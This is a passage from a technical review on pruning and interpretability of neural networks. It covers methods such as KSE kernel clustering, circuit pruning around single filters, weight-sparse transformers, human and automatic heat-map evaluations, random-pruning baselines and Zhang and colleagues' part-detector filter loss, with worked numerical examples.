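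Li and colleagues checked both substitutes on a random sample of feature maps from one small ResNet. Kernel sparsity correlated with the area of the response (0.83), and kernel entropy correlated negatively with the information in it (−0.83). The substitutes worked well there, but this doesn't show that they work equally well in other networks.

After rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1, they combine them into one score, the kernel sparsity and entropy (KSE) indicator:

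v_c = √(s_c ÷ (1 + α e_c))

The parameter α sets the weight of the entropy, and the paper uses α = 1. A map with a sparsity of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.2 scores √(0.9 ÷ 1.2) = 0.87, while a map with a sparsity of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.8 scores √(0.3 ÷ 1.8) = 0.41. A final step rescales the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1 again.

### From the score to a smaller network

The score determines how many different kernels a feature map keeps. Two settings, G and T, control how finely the method grades the maps and how strongly it compresses them. If v_c × G is below 1, the map loses all its kernels. If it is above G − 1, the map keeps all N. In between, the number is N ÷ 2^(G − ⌈v_c G⌉ + T), rounded up, where ⌈v_c G⌉ is v_c × G rounded up to a whole number. With G = 6 and T = 1, the strongest compression they report for ResNet-50, and a layer of 256 filters, the results are:

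| Score | Different kernels kept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 256 |

The standard algorithm k-means then sorts the 256 kernels into that number of groups and replaces each kernel with the average of its group. Each filter stores which averages it uses. The layer still produces 256 feature maps, which matters for a ResNet because a skip connection can only add two sets of maps of the same size. Fine-tuning then adjusts the averages.

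For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this reduced the calculations per image by a factor of 4.7 and the number of weights by a factor of 2.9, from 25.6 million to 8.7 million. The abstract reports a loss of 0.35 percentage points, but this is in top-5 accuracy, which counts how often the right class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-ranked class, fell by 0.84 points, from 76.15% to 75.31%. ThiNet, a method that deletes whole filters, reached a top-1 accuracy of 68.42% with about the same number of weights.

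The indicator accounts for only part of the method's performance. On the smaller ResNet, allowing a map to keep some of its kernels, rather than all or none, raised accuracy by 0.52 points at the same compression. Li and colleagues found that the indicator, which combines sparsity and entropy, did better than either measure alone, but they didn't test random scores.

They call the method interpretable because it shows where a layer is redundant. In the example above, the next layer needs only eight different kernels for one map and all 256 for another. For a photograph of a bird, maps with low scores contained little information about the bird, while maps with scores near 1 showed both the bird and the background. But the score doesn't indicate what pattern a filter detects, so a map for fur could have the same score as a map for wheels. Clustering also doesn't leave many fewer filters to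 interpret, since it mostly reduces the variety of kernels inside them.

### Pruning around one filter

A different approach begins with one filter and removes the parts of the network that hardly affect it. Researchers had already diagrammed by hand how a network builds a feature, such as a car detector that combines windows, wheels and car bodies from the layer before. Such a diagram leaves out many weaker connections, and it is unclear how much of the detector's behaviour the remaining ones explain. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) automated the search and measured how well the reduced network reproduced the filter's responses. They didn't fine-tune the reduced network, so every remaining kernel has its original weights.

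The best set of kernels is too expensive to find by trying every combination, so they score each kernel separately. The criterion they used for most of their experiments, called ActGrad, is:

S = average over all positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

Here a is the kernel's response at one position, and ∂f/∂a is the rate at which the target filter's response f changes when a changes. Their product estimates how much f would change if a became zero. A kernel that responds with 5.0 at a rate of 0.01 scores 0.05, while one that responds with 2.0 at a rate of 0.3 scores 0.6, so the weaker response has the larger estimated effect on the target filter. Hamblin and colleagues added up each kernel's scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and kept the kernels with the highest totals.

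Hamblin and colleagues compared several criteria on 60 filters from each of five networks. ActGrad and two related criteria performed about equally well, and all three did better than choosing kernels by weight size. One of the three, FORCE, recomputes the scores as pruning proceeds, for much the same reason as the greedy CAR algorithm, but this brought no clear advantage. They suggest this may be because each round estimates the change from the previous, already pruned network, so the result can drift away from the original filter.

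### How small the subnetworks are

Hamblin and colleagues then extracted subnetworks for all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet, using a version with fewer filters than the original. They measured how well each subnetwork preserved its filter's responses by correlating the responses before and after pruning. They did this for an ordinary AlexNet and for one they had trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero.

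In the AlexNet with the penalty, every filter kept a correlation above 0.99 when only half of the kernels that could affect it remained. The penalty had made this easier by bringing 37% to 46% of the kernels in layers 3 to 5 close to zero, and it had also lowered the network's accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. When a fifth of the kernels or fewer remained, the results varied widely between filters. A few filters kept a high correlation even with 0.1% of their kernels, but at that level 81% of the subnetworks no longer had a connected path from the image to the filter. That share was 30% with 0.5% of the kernels and 6% with 1%.

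For one filter in layer 3, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce responses highly correlated with the original ones. A single diagram can show all 13, from the pixels to the filter. According to the diagram, the filter responds mainly to a magenta dot at the middle right of its patch. An artificial image designed to excite the original filter had suggested a far more complex feature. Top patches and Network Dissection describe what a filter responds to, while the diagram also shows approximately how the network computes the response.

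### Separating the meanings of a polysemantic filter

A filter that responds to both cats and cars might detect a property they share that people overlook. Alternatively, the network might detect cats and cars through separate paths that lead to the same filter. Pruning can test which explanation is right, because the ActGrad scores depend on the images. If both responses come from a shared property, a subnetwork chosen for cats should also preserve the response to cars.

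Hamblin and colleagues tested a layer 5 filter that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They extracted one subnetwork using only the terrier patches and another using only the metal patches. As they removed more kernels, each subnetwork lost its response to the other category well before it lost its response to its own. The two subnetworks used mostly the same kernels in layer 1 but diverged in later layers. As a control, they divided the patches at random into two mixed halves and repeated the procedure. The resulting subnetworks overlapped heavily, and each preserved the responses to both halves. The subnetworks for a second filter, which responds to monkey faces and written text, also separated by category.

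These results favour the two-route explanation, at least for these two filters. But Hamblin and colleagues searched for filters whose strongest patches fall into distinct clusters, so the examples don't show how many polysemantic filters would separate as cleanly.

Hamblin and colleagues also studied a filter in layer 4 that seemed to have a single clear meaning, concentric circles. They showed it arcs of different sizes and angles, and extracted subnetworks for arcs at two of the angles. Each subnetwork preserved the filter's response to its own angle across sizes and lost the response to other angles. The two subnetworks shared fewer than 10% of their combined kernels. Nearly separate subnetworks therefore don't prove that a filter has unrelated meanings, because they may compute parts of one shape. Someone still has to look at the images to tell the difference.

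Extracting two subnetworks leaves the original filter unchanged. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and replaces such a filter's output with several outputs, each responding to a single concept.

### Training language models with few connections

The penalty in Hamblin and colleagues' second AlexNet encouraged sparsity during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took this much further with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

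They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still perform it when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later step copies the type to the end of the text.

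The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems.

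*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in these transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that sparse models still use different circuits for differently worded versions of a task, so one small circuit may explain only one version.

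All these results concern language models. Siyu Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested removing single weights from a vision transformer after ordinary training, which takes less compute than training a sparse network from scratch. The circuit for an image class contained on average 15.0% of the units in the original network, and 15.6% to 15.9% in networks that had lost 70% or 90% of their weights. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organize a network's computation around its few connections, while pruning starts from a computation already organized for many. The experiments can't confirm this because they included no vision network trained sparsely from scratch, and they did not test deleting whole filters.

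Small circuits may not require a sparse network. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted class circuits from ordinary vision transformers. These circuits kept nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. Zhang cites experiments in which Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to divide into clusters. The circuits for each class became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialized for particular classes.

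## Tests of whether pruned networks are easier to understand

A pruned network has fewer parts to study, but each part may be no easier to understand. Removing unnecessary weights could make the remaining filters clearer, or it could leave too few weights for each pattern to have its own filter, so that the remaining filters mix more patterns. Most studies of this question removed individual weights, so their results apply only indirectly to removing whole filters.

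### Counting filters that match a concept

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, applied Network Dissection to ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from an early point in the original training, and retrained the network. This left 80% of the weights after one round, 64% after two and 16.8% after eight. The procedure comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone from its original starting weights.

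At each stage, Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 filters near the end of the network and counted those that matched a concept with a score above 0.05. In three networks with different starting weights, the count stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained. It then declined gradually, as did accuracy, which was one percentage point below the original when 10% of the weights remained. The number of different concepts followed the same pattern, and concepts for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear. (The abstract puts the turning point later, at more than 90% of weights removed.)

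Pruning therefore didn't make networks more interpretable by this measure, and it made them less interpretable only once it also reduced accuracy. A network that had lost five sixths of its weights had about as many concept detectors as before, so the unnecessary weights had apparently not been making the filters harder to understand.

Although the totals were stable, individual filters changed. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the filters that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of these matched the same concept as before, so only about 56% of the original detectors kept their label. Retraining from an early stage may explain part of this change, but a filter's label in the pruned network is still an unreliable guide to what that filter detected in the original.

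All 2,048 filters remained after pruning, so a person would have had just as many to inspect. Frankle and Bau suggest that deleting whole filters could have a different effect. The network might lose concept detectors because it has less capacity, or it might lose only filters that matched no concept. In the second case, deleting 500 such filters from a layer with 1,000 detectors among 2,048 filters would raise the share of detectors from 49% to 65%. Their experiments don't show which would happen.

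Two later studies also gave mixed results. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) reports that von Rad and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and an automatic interpretability score in GoogLeNet. But *Concept-Monitor* (2023), which tracks individual units during training, found that some units in a late layer matched a concept after four rounds of pruning and not after one, even though the remaining weights had just been reset to their random starting values. The choice of which weights to remove was apparently enough to create detectors for simple concepts such as colours.

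### Asking people to judge heat maps

Other studies test whether pruning makes a network's answers easier to explain. Many use heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that most influenced the answer. A common method, Grad-CAM, calculates them from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by the average rate at which the score for the chosen class rises with the map's responses. It then adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the heat map has a value of 1.8 where their responses are 4 and 1. Where their responses are 0 and 5, the total is −1.0, which becomes zero.

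Weber, Merkle and colleagues, in *Less is More* (2023; journal version Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2025), showed such maps to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They used a VGG-16 that classified photographs into ten categories, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. They removed the smallest weights from its convolutional layers and retrained it, producing versions with a half, a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the convolutional weights. They collected 37,500 answers but don't report how many people gave them.

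In the first kind of task, people saw a photograph with heat maps from two versions of the network and chose the more reasonable heat map. In a pilot study, when people had a preference, they chose the network with half its weights over the original 53.4% of the time, but chose the network with 1/32 of its weights over the original only 47.1% of the time. Both results differ from 50% by somewhat more than chance would usually produce.

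The preference for light pruning almost vanished in the main experiment, which used a scale from −2 to 2 and collected 2,500 answers for each pair of networks. On average, people rated the heat maps of the pruned networks higher than those of the original by 0.013 (half the weights), 0.010 (a quarter) and 0.027 (an eighth). Answers about the same pair of maps typically varied by about one point, so chance could easily produce averages of 0.02 in either direction. People also agreed very little with one another, scoring 0.09 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

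The second kind of task had a correct answer. Weber and colleagues covered the 90% of each image that the heat map rated least important and asked people to name the object from the list of ten categories:

| Weights left | Correct | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.8% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| A half | 86.4% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| A quarter | 82.1% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| An eighth | 81.2% | 5.4% | 13.4% |
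| A thirty-second | 81.3% | 4.5% | 14.2% |

Weber and colleagues conclude that removing half the weights is a "sweet spot" that improves both the network's accuracy and its explanations. But the improvement in the table is 14 answers out of 2,500, which could be due to chance. The losses of about four points with heavier pruning are too large to be explained that way. It is safer to conclude that heavier pruning did some harm and light pruning did none.

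The task also measures how much of the object a heat map uncovers, which is not the same as how well a person understands the network. For one photograph of a chainsaw, the maps from the original network and the two most heavily pruned networks highlighted the user's pose and a tree. The maps from the other two pruned networks highlighted the saw, and more people recognized it. But if the network relied on the tree, a map of the tree may be a correct explanation, and it would be more useful to someone looking for errors.

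### Scoring heat maps automatically

Cassano and colleagues used outlines of the objects instead of human judges. They calculated the share of a heat map's total value that falls inside the outline, so a map with 60 of its 100 units on the object scores 0.6. They pruned two convolutional networks and two transformers in steps, retraining after each step. Accuracy and heat-map scores both improved with 15% of the weights removed from ResNet-18 and 25.8% removed from ResNet-50.

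With heavier pruning, the accuracy of both convolutional networks fell, but their heat-map scores stayed stable or rose. This may reflect a weakness of the measure more than a benefit of pruning. Cassano and colleagues show a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, which the original ResNet-50 classified as a sturgeon. As they removed more weights, the network classified it as a chameleon and then as a Komodo dragon, and the heat maps came to emphasize the scaly skin and the pattern of a net. Since the scales are on the fish, a map can highlight the right place while the network's answer gets worse. Cassano and colleagues conclude that pruning generally makes networks less interpretable, except in particular settings. The scores of the two transformers mostly fell along with their accuracy.

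They also tested the networks on distorted pictures, partly to find out whether pruning makes a network rely more on shape. Accuracy on these pictures generally fell with pruning, although the survival of edge and curve filters in the pruned AlexNet would suggest a greater reliance on shape. ResNet-18 improved on silhouettes at some levels of pruning, but it sometimes also improved on pictures with altered colours, so its gains were not specific to shape.

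Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, applied several measures to the same networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the ten categories that Weber and colleagues had used, and removed between 10% and 70% of its weights. The pruned networks' accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the original. They then used Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients to map the importance of individual pixels.

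Suwal and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how far importance is concentrated in a few pixels. It is 0 when all pixels are equally important and close to 1 when one pixel among many has all the importance. Concentration was highest with 10% of the weights removed for Vanilla Gradients and 20% for Integrated Gradients. To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-rated pixels from the images and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. A rapid fall means that the map had identified pixels the network depended on. Vanilla Gradients did best on this test at 20% pruning, and Integrated Gradients at 50% to 70%. The best amount of pruning therefore depends on the type of map and on what the researcher measures.

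Suwal and colleagues also used a method called CRAFT to find patterns that recur in the network's responses to pieces of an image, and ranked these patterns by their influence on the answer. For the class "parachute", the original network's top patterns were brightly coloured canopies against the sky. Removing up to 20% of the weights left these patterns mostly intact, but from 30% onwards they were increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and water. At 70%, the top pattern still contained parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant, even though accuracy was nearly unchanged.

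This finding disagrees with that of Frankle and Bau, who found no decline until they had removed 83% of the weights. Suwal and colleagues' evidence is weaker because they judged the patterns by eye and for only one class. But Network Dissection could miss this kind of change, because a filter that came to respond to more unrelated patterns could still count as a detector.

### What survival after pruning proves

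Pruning could also help a reader by identifying the filters that matter most. This works only if the choice of filters makes a difference. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, tested this by deleting filters at random from a VGG-16 with an accuracy of 69% on ImageNet. They pruned one layer at a time, starting with the last, and fine-tuned the network after each layer. They then compared the results with those of six criteria for choosing filters. The table shows accuracy for random deletion and three of these criteria:

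| How they chose filters | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Lowest average response | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| At random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Lowest sensitivity | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Random deletion did better than four of the six criteria at every level, and the best criterion beat it by only about two points. Sensitivity, which did worst, is the most similar of the six to the CAR index because it estimates how strongly each filter affects the network's error. But it makes this estimate from gradients and doesn't measure what happens when the filter is removed. Mittal and colleagues conclude that pruned networks recover because fine-tuning can repair the damage, not because the criterion found the unimportant filters.

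They found something similar when they chose filters for particular classes. They pruned one network for 52 ImageNet classes that match the categories in an object detection test, and another for 52 random classes. Both did equally well after fine-tuning on the detection task. In a longer paper, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), they extended the result to image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and the randomly pruned network sometimes outperformed the original.

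Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, went further and discarded the surviving weights. They built networks with the same number of filters per layer as the pruned ones and trained them from random starting weights. In one test, they pruned a ResNet-34 with an accuracy of 73.3% in two ways. After fine-tuning, the pruned networks reached 72.6% and 72.3%, while networks of the same shape trained from scratch reached 73.0% and 72.9%. The networks trained from scratch had more passes through the data than the original, because each pass takes less computing in a smaller network. With the same number of passes as the original, they reached 72.8% and 72.6%.

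Liu and colleagues got a different result when they removed single weights from networks trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning, but only 74.9% when they trained the same sparse network from scratch. The remaining connections and their weights may therefore matter more in sparse networks than the choice of filters does in filter pruning.

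Later work disputed the comparison for whole filters. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) attributes the result to a poor choice of learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step of fine-tuning. With a better learning rate, the pruned ResNet-34 did better than the network trained from scratch. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) points out that the dispute is only about whether inherited weights help when someone has fixed the number of filters per layer in advance.

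A difference of a fraction of a point between pruning methods matters little for interpretation. Different sets of filters worked about equally well in LeNet, and the results for random pruning extend this finding to a much larger network. A filter's survival therefore doesn't show that the task requires it. It may not show that the original network relied on it more than on the filters that were removed, since fine-tuning can change the remaining filters to compensate for the removed ones.

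The objection is weaker for CAR scores measured without fine-tuning, because the network is fixed and a high score shows that this particular network depends on the filter. Abbasi-Asl and Yu's fine-tuning also left the network less able to replace what it had lost, because it kept the pruned layer's weights fixed. But a claim about what one trained network depends on is weaker than a claim about which patterns are needed to recognize objects.

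How many filters a layer needs may be a more reliable finding than which filters it needs. Liu and colleagues ran a method that automatically chooses the number of filters to keep in each layer five times on VGG-16. Layers 2 to 6 kept nearly all their filters in every run, while layer 11 kept about 48 of its 512, plus or minus three. These counts show where VGG-16 is redundant, although in ResNets the method removed a similar share of filters throughout the network.

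None of the studies of heat maps or concept detectors described above included a small network trained from scratch. Frankle and Bau, Weber and colleagues, Cassano and colleagues, and Suwal and colleagues all compared pruned networks with larger originals. If a pruned network were easier to understand, their designs couldn't show whether the cause was the pruning or just the smaller number of weights. If it was the number of weights, training a small network from scratch would be simpler.

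### Losses that the average conceals

As in the pruned AlexNet, average accuracy can hide larger losses on particular classes. If 50 of 1,000 classes lose 20 points each and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only one point. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied such losses in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* According to Suwal and colleagues' summary of the paper, compressed networks may forget certain examples. Hooker and colleagues didn't examine whether explanations also became worse.

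The human study suggests that explanations change unevenly too. When Weber and colleagues cut the weights to a quarter, the share of correct answers fell from 88.0% to 71.2% for parachutes but rose from 90.0% to 95.6% for dogs. Suwal and colleagues saw the patterns blur in the parachute class, so their example may be worse than most.

Uneven losses are a particular problem for anyone who studies a pruned network to understand the original. On images that only the original classifies correctly, the pruned network computes something different, so an explanation of it doesn't apply to the original. Tests of explanations can miss these images. For their pilot study, Weber and colleagues chose 500 photographs that all three networks had classified correctly, which excluded any that were misclassified only after pruning.

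### Compressed models of the visual brain

Neuroscientists have a different use for small networks, which is to learn about the brain. They use convolutional networks to predict how the brain responds to images and films, then try to learn from the network that predicts best. A voxelwise encoding model makes a separate prediction for each voxel, a small cube of tissue in a brain scan. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025) compressed models that predict brain activity in people watching natural films. Their co-author Abbasi-Asl introduced the CAR index with Yu.

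The researchers pruned filters and connections and also simplified each voxel's receptive field, the part of the picture to which it responds. They did this by selecting the best centre and size for the field. A reader can then compare voxels by these two properties instead of by thousands of weights.

Kamali and colleagues report three benefits of compression. The compressed models were better at identifying which film clip had produced a given pattern of brain activity, when tested on held-out clips. They also gave more stable descriptions of the patterns each voxel responds to. Stability matters because a description that changes from one model to another reflects the models more than the brain. Finally, the simplified receptive fields became larger and more central along the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas involved in recognizing objects.

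These benefits are compatible with the weaker results for image classifiers. Stability is a different standard from the number of concept detectors or the appearance of a heat map. The receptive fields became readable because Kamali and colleagues gave them a simple form, not because pruning revealed one that was already there.

Researchers studying macaque monkeys compressed a network much further. According to the abstract quoted in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, they built a network of 60 million weights to predict the responses of neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. They then found compact models with 5,000 times fewer weights, or about 12,000, that predicted the responses about as accurately. Only after the compression did the researchers discover that the compact models had similar filters in their early layers. A model this small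 can be studied in detail, but it predicts the responses of neurons in one brain area, while the classifiers in the other studies had to distinguish up to 1,000 kinds of object.

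## Training each filter to detect one object part

Zhang and colleagues changed how a network is trained, rather than pruning it afterwards, so that each filter in the last convolutional layers would respond to a single object part. A person could then tell which parts of an animal the network had used to classify a picture, and notice when it had used the wrong evidence. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the first paper, gives the example of a network that used the appearance of people's eyes to predict whether they were wearing lipstick.

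The training images need only class labels, not part labels, and each filter comes to detect its own part during training. To achieve this, Zhang and colleagues add a mask layer and a filter loss to an ordinary network. The mask layer suppresses a filter's responses away from its strongest one, and the filter loss adds a training penalty for responses in the wrong places. Both use the same set of templates.

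### Templates for a single peak

A template is an ideal feature map. For a map of n by n positions there are n² positive templates, one for each place where the part could be, and one negative template for images that don't contain the part. The values in a positive template are:

t = τ × max(1 − β × d ÷ n, −1)

Here d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the template's centre, and β, which is about 4, sets how quickly the values fall with distance. The constant τ = 0.5/n² keeps the numbers small. The negative template is −τ everywhere.

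On a 3 by 3 map with β = 4, τ is 1/18, and a positive template has the value τ at its centre. One step away, the value is (1 − 4/3) × τ, or −τ/3. Two steps away, the formula would give −5τ/3, but the lower limit raises this to −τ. The template for the top left corner is therefore τ times the matrix with rows (1, −1/3, −1), (−1/3, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1).

To measure how well a feature map fits a template, Zhang and colleagues multiply the two position by position and add up the products. Suppose one map has a response of 36 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and another map has a second response of 36 in the bottom right corner:

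| Template | Fit with one peak | Fit with two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Bottom right | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Centre | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Negative | −2.0 | −4.0 |

The map with one peak fits the top left template well. In the other map, the second peak contributes −2.0 to the fit with that template and cancels the first peak's contribution, so no template fits well and two fit equally. This is why the templates contain negative values. If their lowest value were zero, the second peak would add nothing to that fit, and both maps would have a fit of 2.0 with the top left template.

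### The mask layer

The mask layer is applied to every image the network processes, during and after training. It finds the filter's strongest response, multiplies the feature map by the positive template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. If a 3 by 3 map has a 36 in one corner and a 35 in the opposite one, the mask sets the 35 to zero, and the factor τ reduces the 36 to 2.

On larger maps, the mask keeps a small neighbourhood around the peak. The last convolutional layer of a standard VGG-16, for example, produces 14 by 14 maps. With β = 4, the mask keeps the positions up to three steps from the peak, at most 25 of the 196. The mask's weight one step away is 71% of its weight at the peak, and three steps away it is 14%.

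The mask layer has to use a positive template for every image, including images without the part, because the class of a new image isn't known in advance.

### The filter loss

Masking hides a filter's stray responses from the next layer, but the filter may still produce them. The filter loss penalizes them directly. It is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's feature maps and the templates, which stand for the possible locations of the part:

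Loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) log(p(x|T) ÷ p(x))

The outer sum runs over all templates T, and the inner sum runs over the feature maps x of the training images. With the papers' settings, every template has the same prior probability p(T), which is 1/10 for a 3 by 3 map. p(x|T) is e raised to the fit between x and T, divided by the sum of the same exponential over all the maps. p(x) is the average of p(x|T) over the templates.

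Suppose there are two images, one that contains the part and one that doesn't. There are also two templates, the top left one and the negative one, each with a probability of one half. The filter has a single peak of 36 in the top left corner for the first image and no activation for the second. A map with no activation has a fit of 0 with any template. For the top left template, the two maps therefore have the values e² = 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. For the negative template, the probabilities are reversed. Knowing the template thus removes much of the uncertainty about the map, and the mutual information is 0.47 bits.

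If the filter also responds in the bottom right corner of the first image, the top left template fits both maps equally badly, with a probability of 0.5 for each. The mutual information falls to 0.26 bits, so the loss rises from −0.47 to −0.26. Because training reduces the loss, it favours the single peak.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues simplify the calculation by using only one target template for each map. They first assign the filter to the category whose images produce the largest total response on average. A filter with an average total of 120 on cats and 40 on dogs becomes a cat filter. For a picture of a cat, the map's target is the positive template centred on its strongest response. For any other picture, the target is the negative template.

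Each training step then changes the responses in proportion to the values of the target template, provided that the map already fits this template better than it fits the templates on average. On cats, the step strengthens the responses around the peak and weakens those further away. On other animals, it weakens all of them. The filter also receives the usual corrections for classification errors, and the weight of the filter loss declines as training goes on. (Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should take the formula for this step from the appendix, because the version in the body of both papers lacks a minus sign.)

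### Uncertainty about the category and about the location

Mutual information measures a reduction in uncertainty, so the loss can be split into entropies:

Loss = −H(T) + H(T′|X) + Σ p(T⁺, x) H(T⁺|X = x)

The term H(T) is the uncertainty about the template before anyone has seen the feature map. It is constant, so training can't change it.

The inter-category entropy, H(T′|X), measures the remaining uncertainty about whether the map matches one of the positive templates or the negative one, and therefore about whether the picture shows the filter's category. A filter that activates clearly on cats and not on anything else has a low inter-category entropy.

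The last term contains the spatial entropy, H(T⁺|X = x), which measures the uncertainty about where the part is, assuming it is present. In the 3 by 3 example with all nine positive templates, and with the totals in the denominators treated as equal, the map with one peak gives the top left template a probability of 80%, and the spatial entropy is 1.26 bits. The map with two peaks gives each of the two corner templates a probability of 43%, and the entropy is 1.82 bits.

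Both papers give the formula for spatial entropy as Σ p log p, without the minus sign that entropy needs. As printed, the formula would reward filters for spreading their responses over the whole map, but the surrounding text makes clear that Zhang and colleagues mean the ordinary entropy.

The two entropies correspond to the two problems of ordinary filters, dependence on many classes and responses to unrelated patterns. But minimizing them produces part detectors only under certain assumptions, including that categories don't share parts. In the extended paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the eyes of dogs and cats count as different parts because their surroundings differ. They also assume that a shape that recurs across an object is probably a texture. An animal's two eyes are an exception, and in the first paper they suggest that the network may use separate filters for the left and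 right eyes.

### Networks and images

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-16 and two networks with fewer layers, VGG-M and VGG-S. In each, they added a convolutional layer on top of the last one and applied the mask and the loss to every filter in both layers. In the VGG networks, the added layer has 512 filters of 3 × 3 × 512 weights, or about 2.4 million weights. The lower layers started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the new layer and the fully connected layers started from scratch. They then trained all the layers together.

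The images came from three collections with labelled animal parts. VOC Part covers six animals, ILSVRC Part covers 30, and CUB200 contains 11,800 pictures of birds. Zhang and colleagues used the part labels only to evaluate the filters. Most of the networks learned to distinguish pictures of one animal, such as a bird, from all other pictures. For these networks, they cropped the pictures of the target animal to its bounding box, so training still required knowing where the whole animal was.

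### Part interpretability and location instability

Part interpretability is a measure adapted from Network Dissection. For each image, Zhang and colleagues compare the region of a filter's strongest responses with the labelled parts. They count a match only if the intersection over union is above 0.2, while Network Dissection uses a threshold of 0.04. For example, two 300-pixel regions must share more than 100 pixels to match.

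The filter's score for a part is the share of images containing that part in which the filter matches it. Its part interpretability is its highest score for any part. A filter that matches the head in 70% of bird pictures and the torso in 30% has a part interpretability of 0.70. Matching other parts as well does not lower this value. The parts are also broad, since birds are divided into four and the torso includes the neck and wings.

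Location instability uses only the position of a filter's strongest response. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from this position to a labelled landmark, such as the centre of the head, and divide it by the diagonal of the image. They do this for the 100 images with the strongest responses and calculate the standard deviation of the distances. If the distances in three images are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, the standard deviation is 0.02. If they are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, it is 0.15, which suggests that the filter doesn't consistently respond to one part of the animal. The location instability of a layer is the average over all its filters and landmarks, and lower values are better.

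Zhang and colleagues acknowledge limits in both measures. Part interpretability assumes that a filter's region coincides with a named part, but many of their filters respond to regions such as the joint between torso and tail. Part interpretability also depends on estimating which pixels caused a response, and the available methods give only an approximate size for this region. Location instability avoids both problems but assumes that the distances between an animal's parts stay roughly constant, so it would fail for the head and tail of a snake. They conclude that how to evaluate filters is still an open problem.

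Location instability has another weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. In pictures cropped to the animal, the head and torso each tend to be in similar places from one picture to the next. A filter that always peaked in the middle of the picture could therefore get a fairly good score without detecting any part.

### Gains on both measures

For networks that recognize a single animal from VOC Part, Zhang and colleagues report these averages over the six animals:

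| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, modified | Location instability, ordinary | Location instability, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.089 |

Part interpretability rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and animal and fell only for VGG-S on sheep, from 0.287 to 0.251. Part interpretability also rose in the networks that distinguish all six animals, for instance from 0.723 to 0.897 in a VGG-16.

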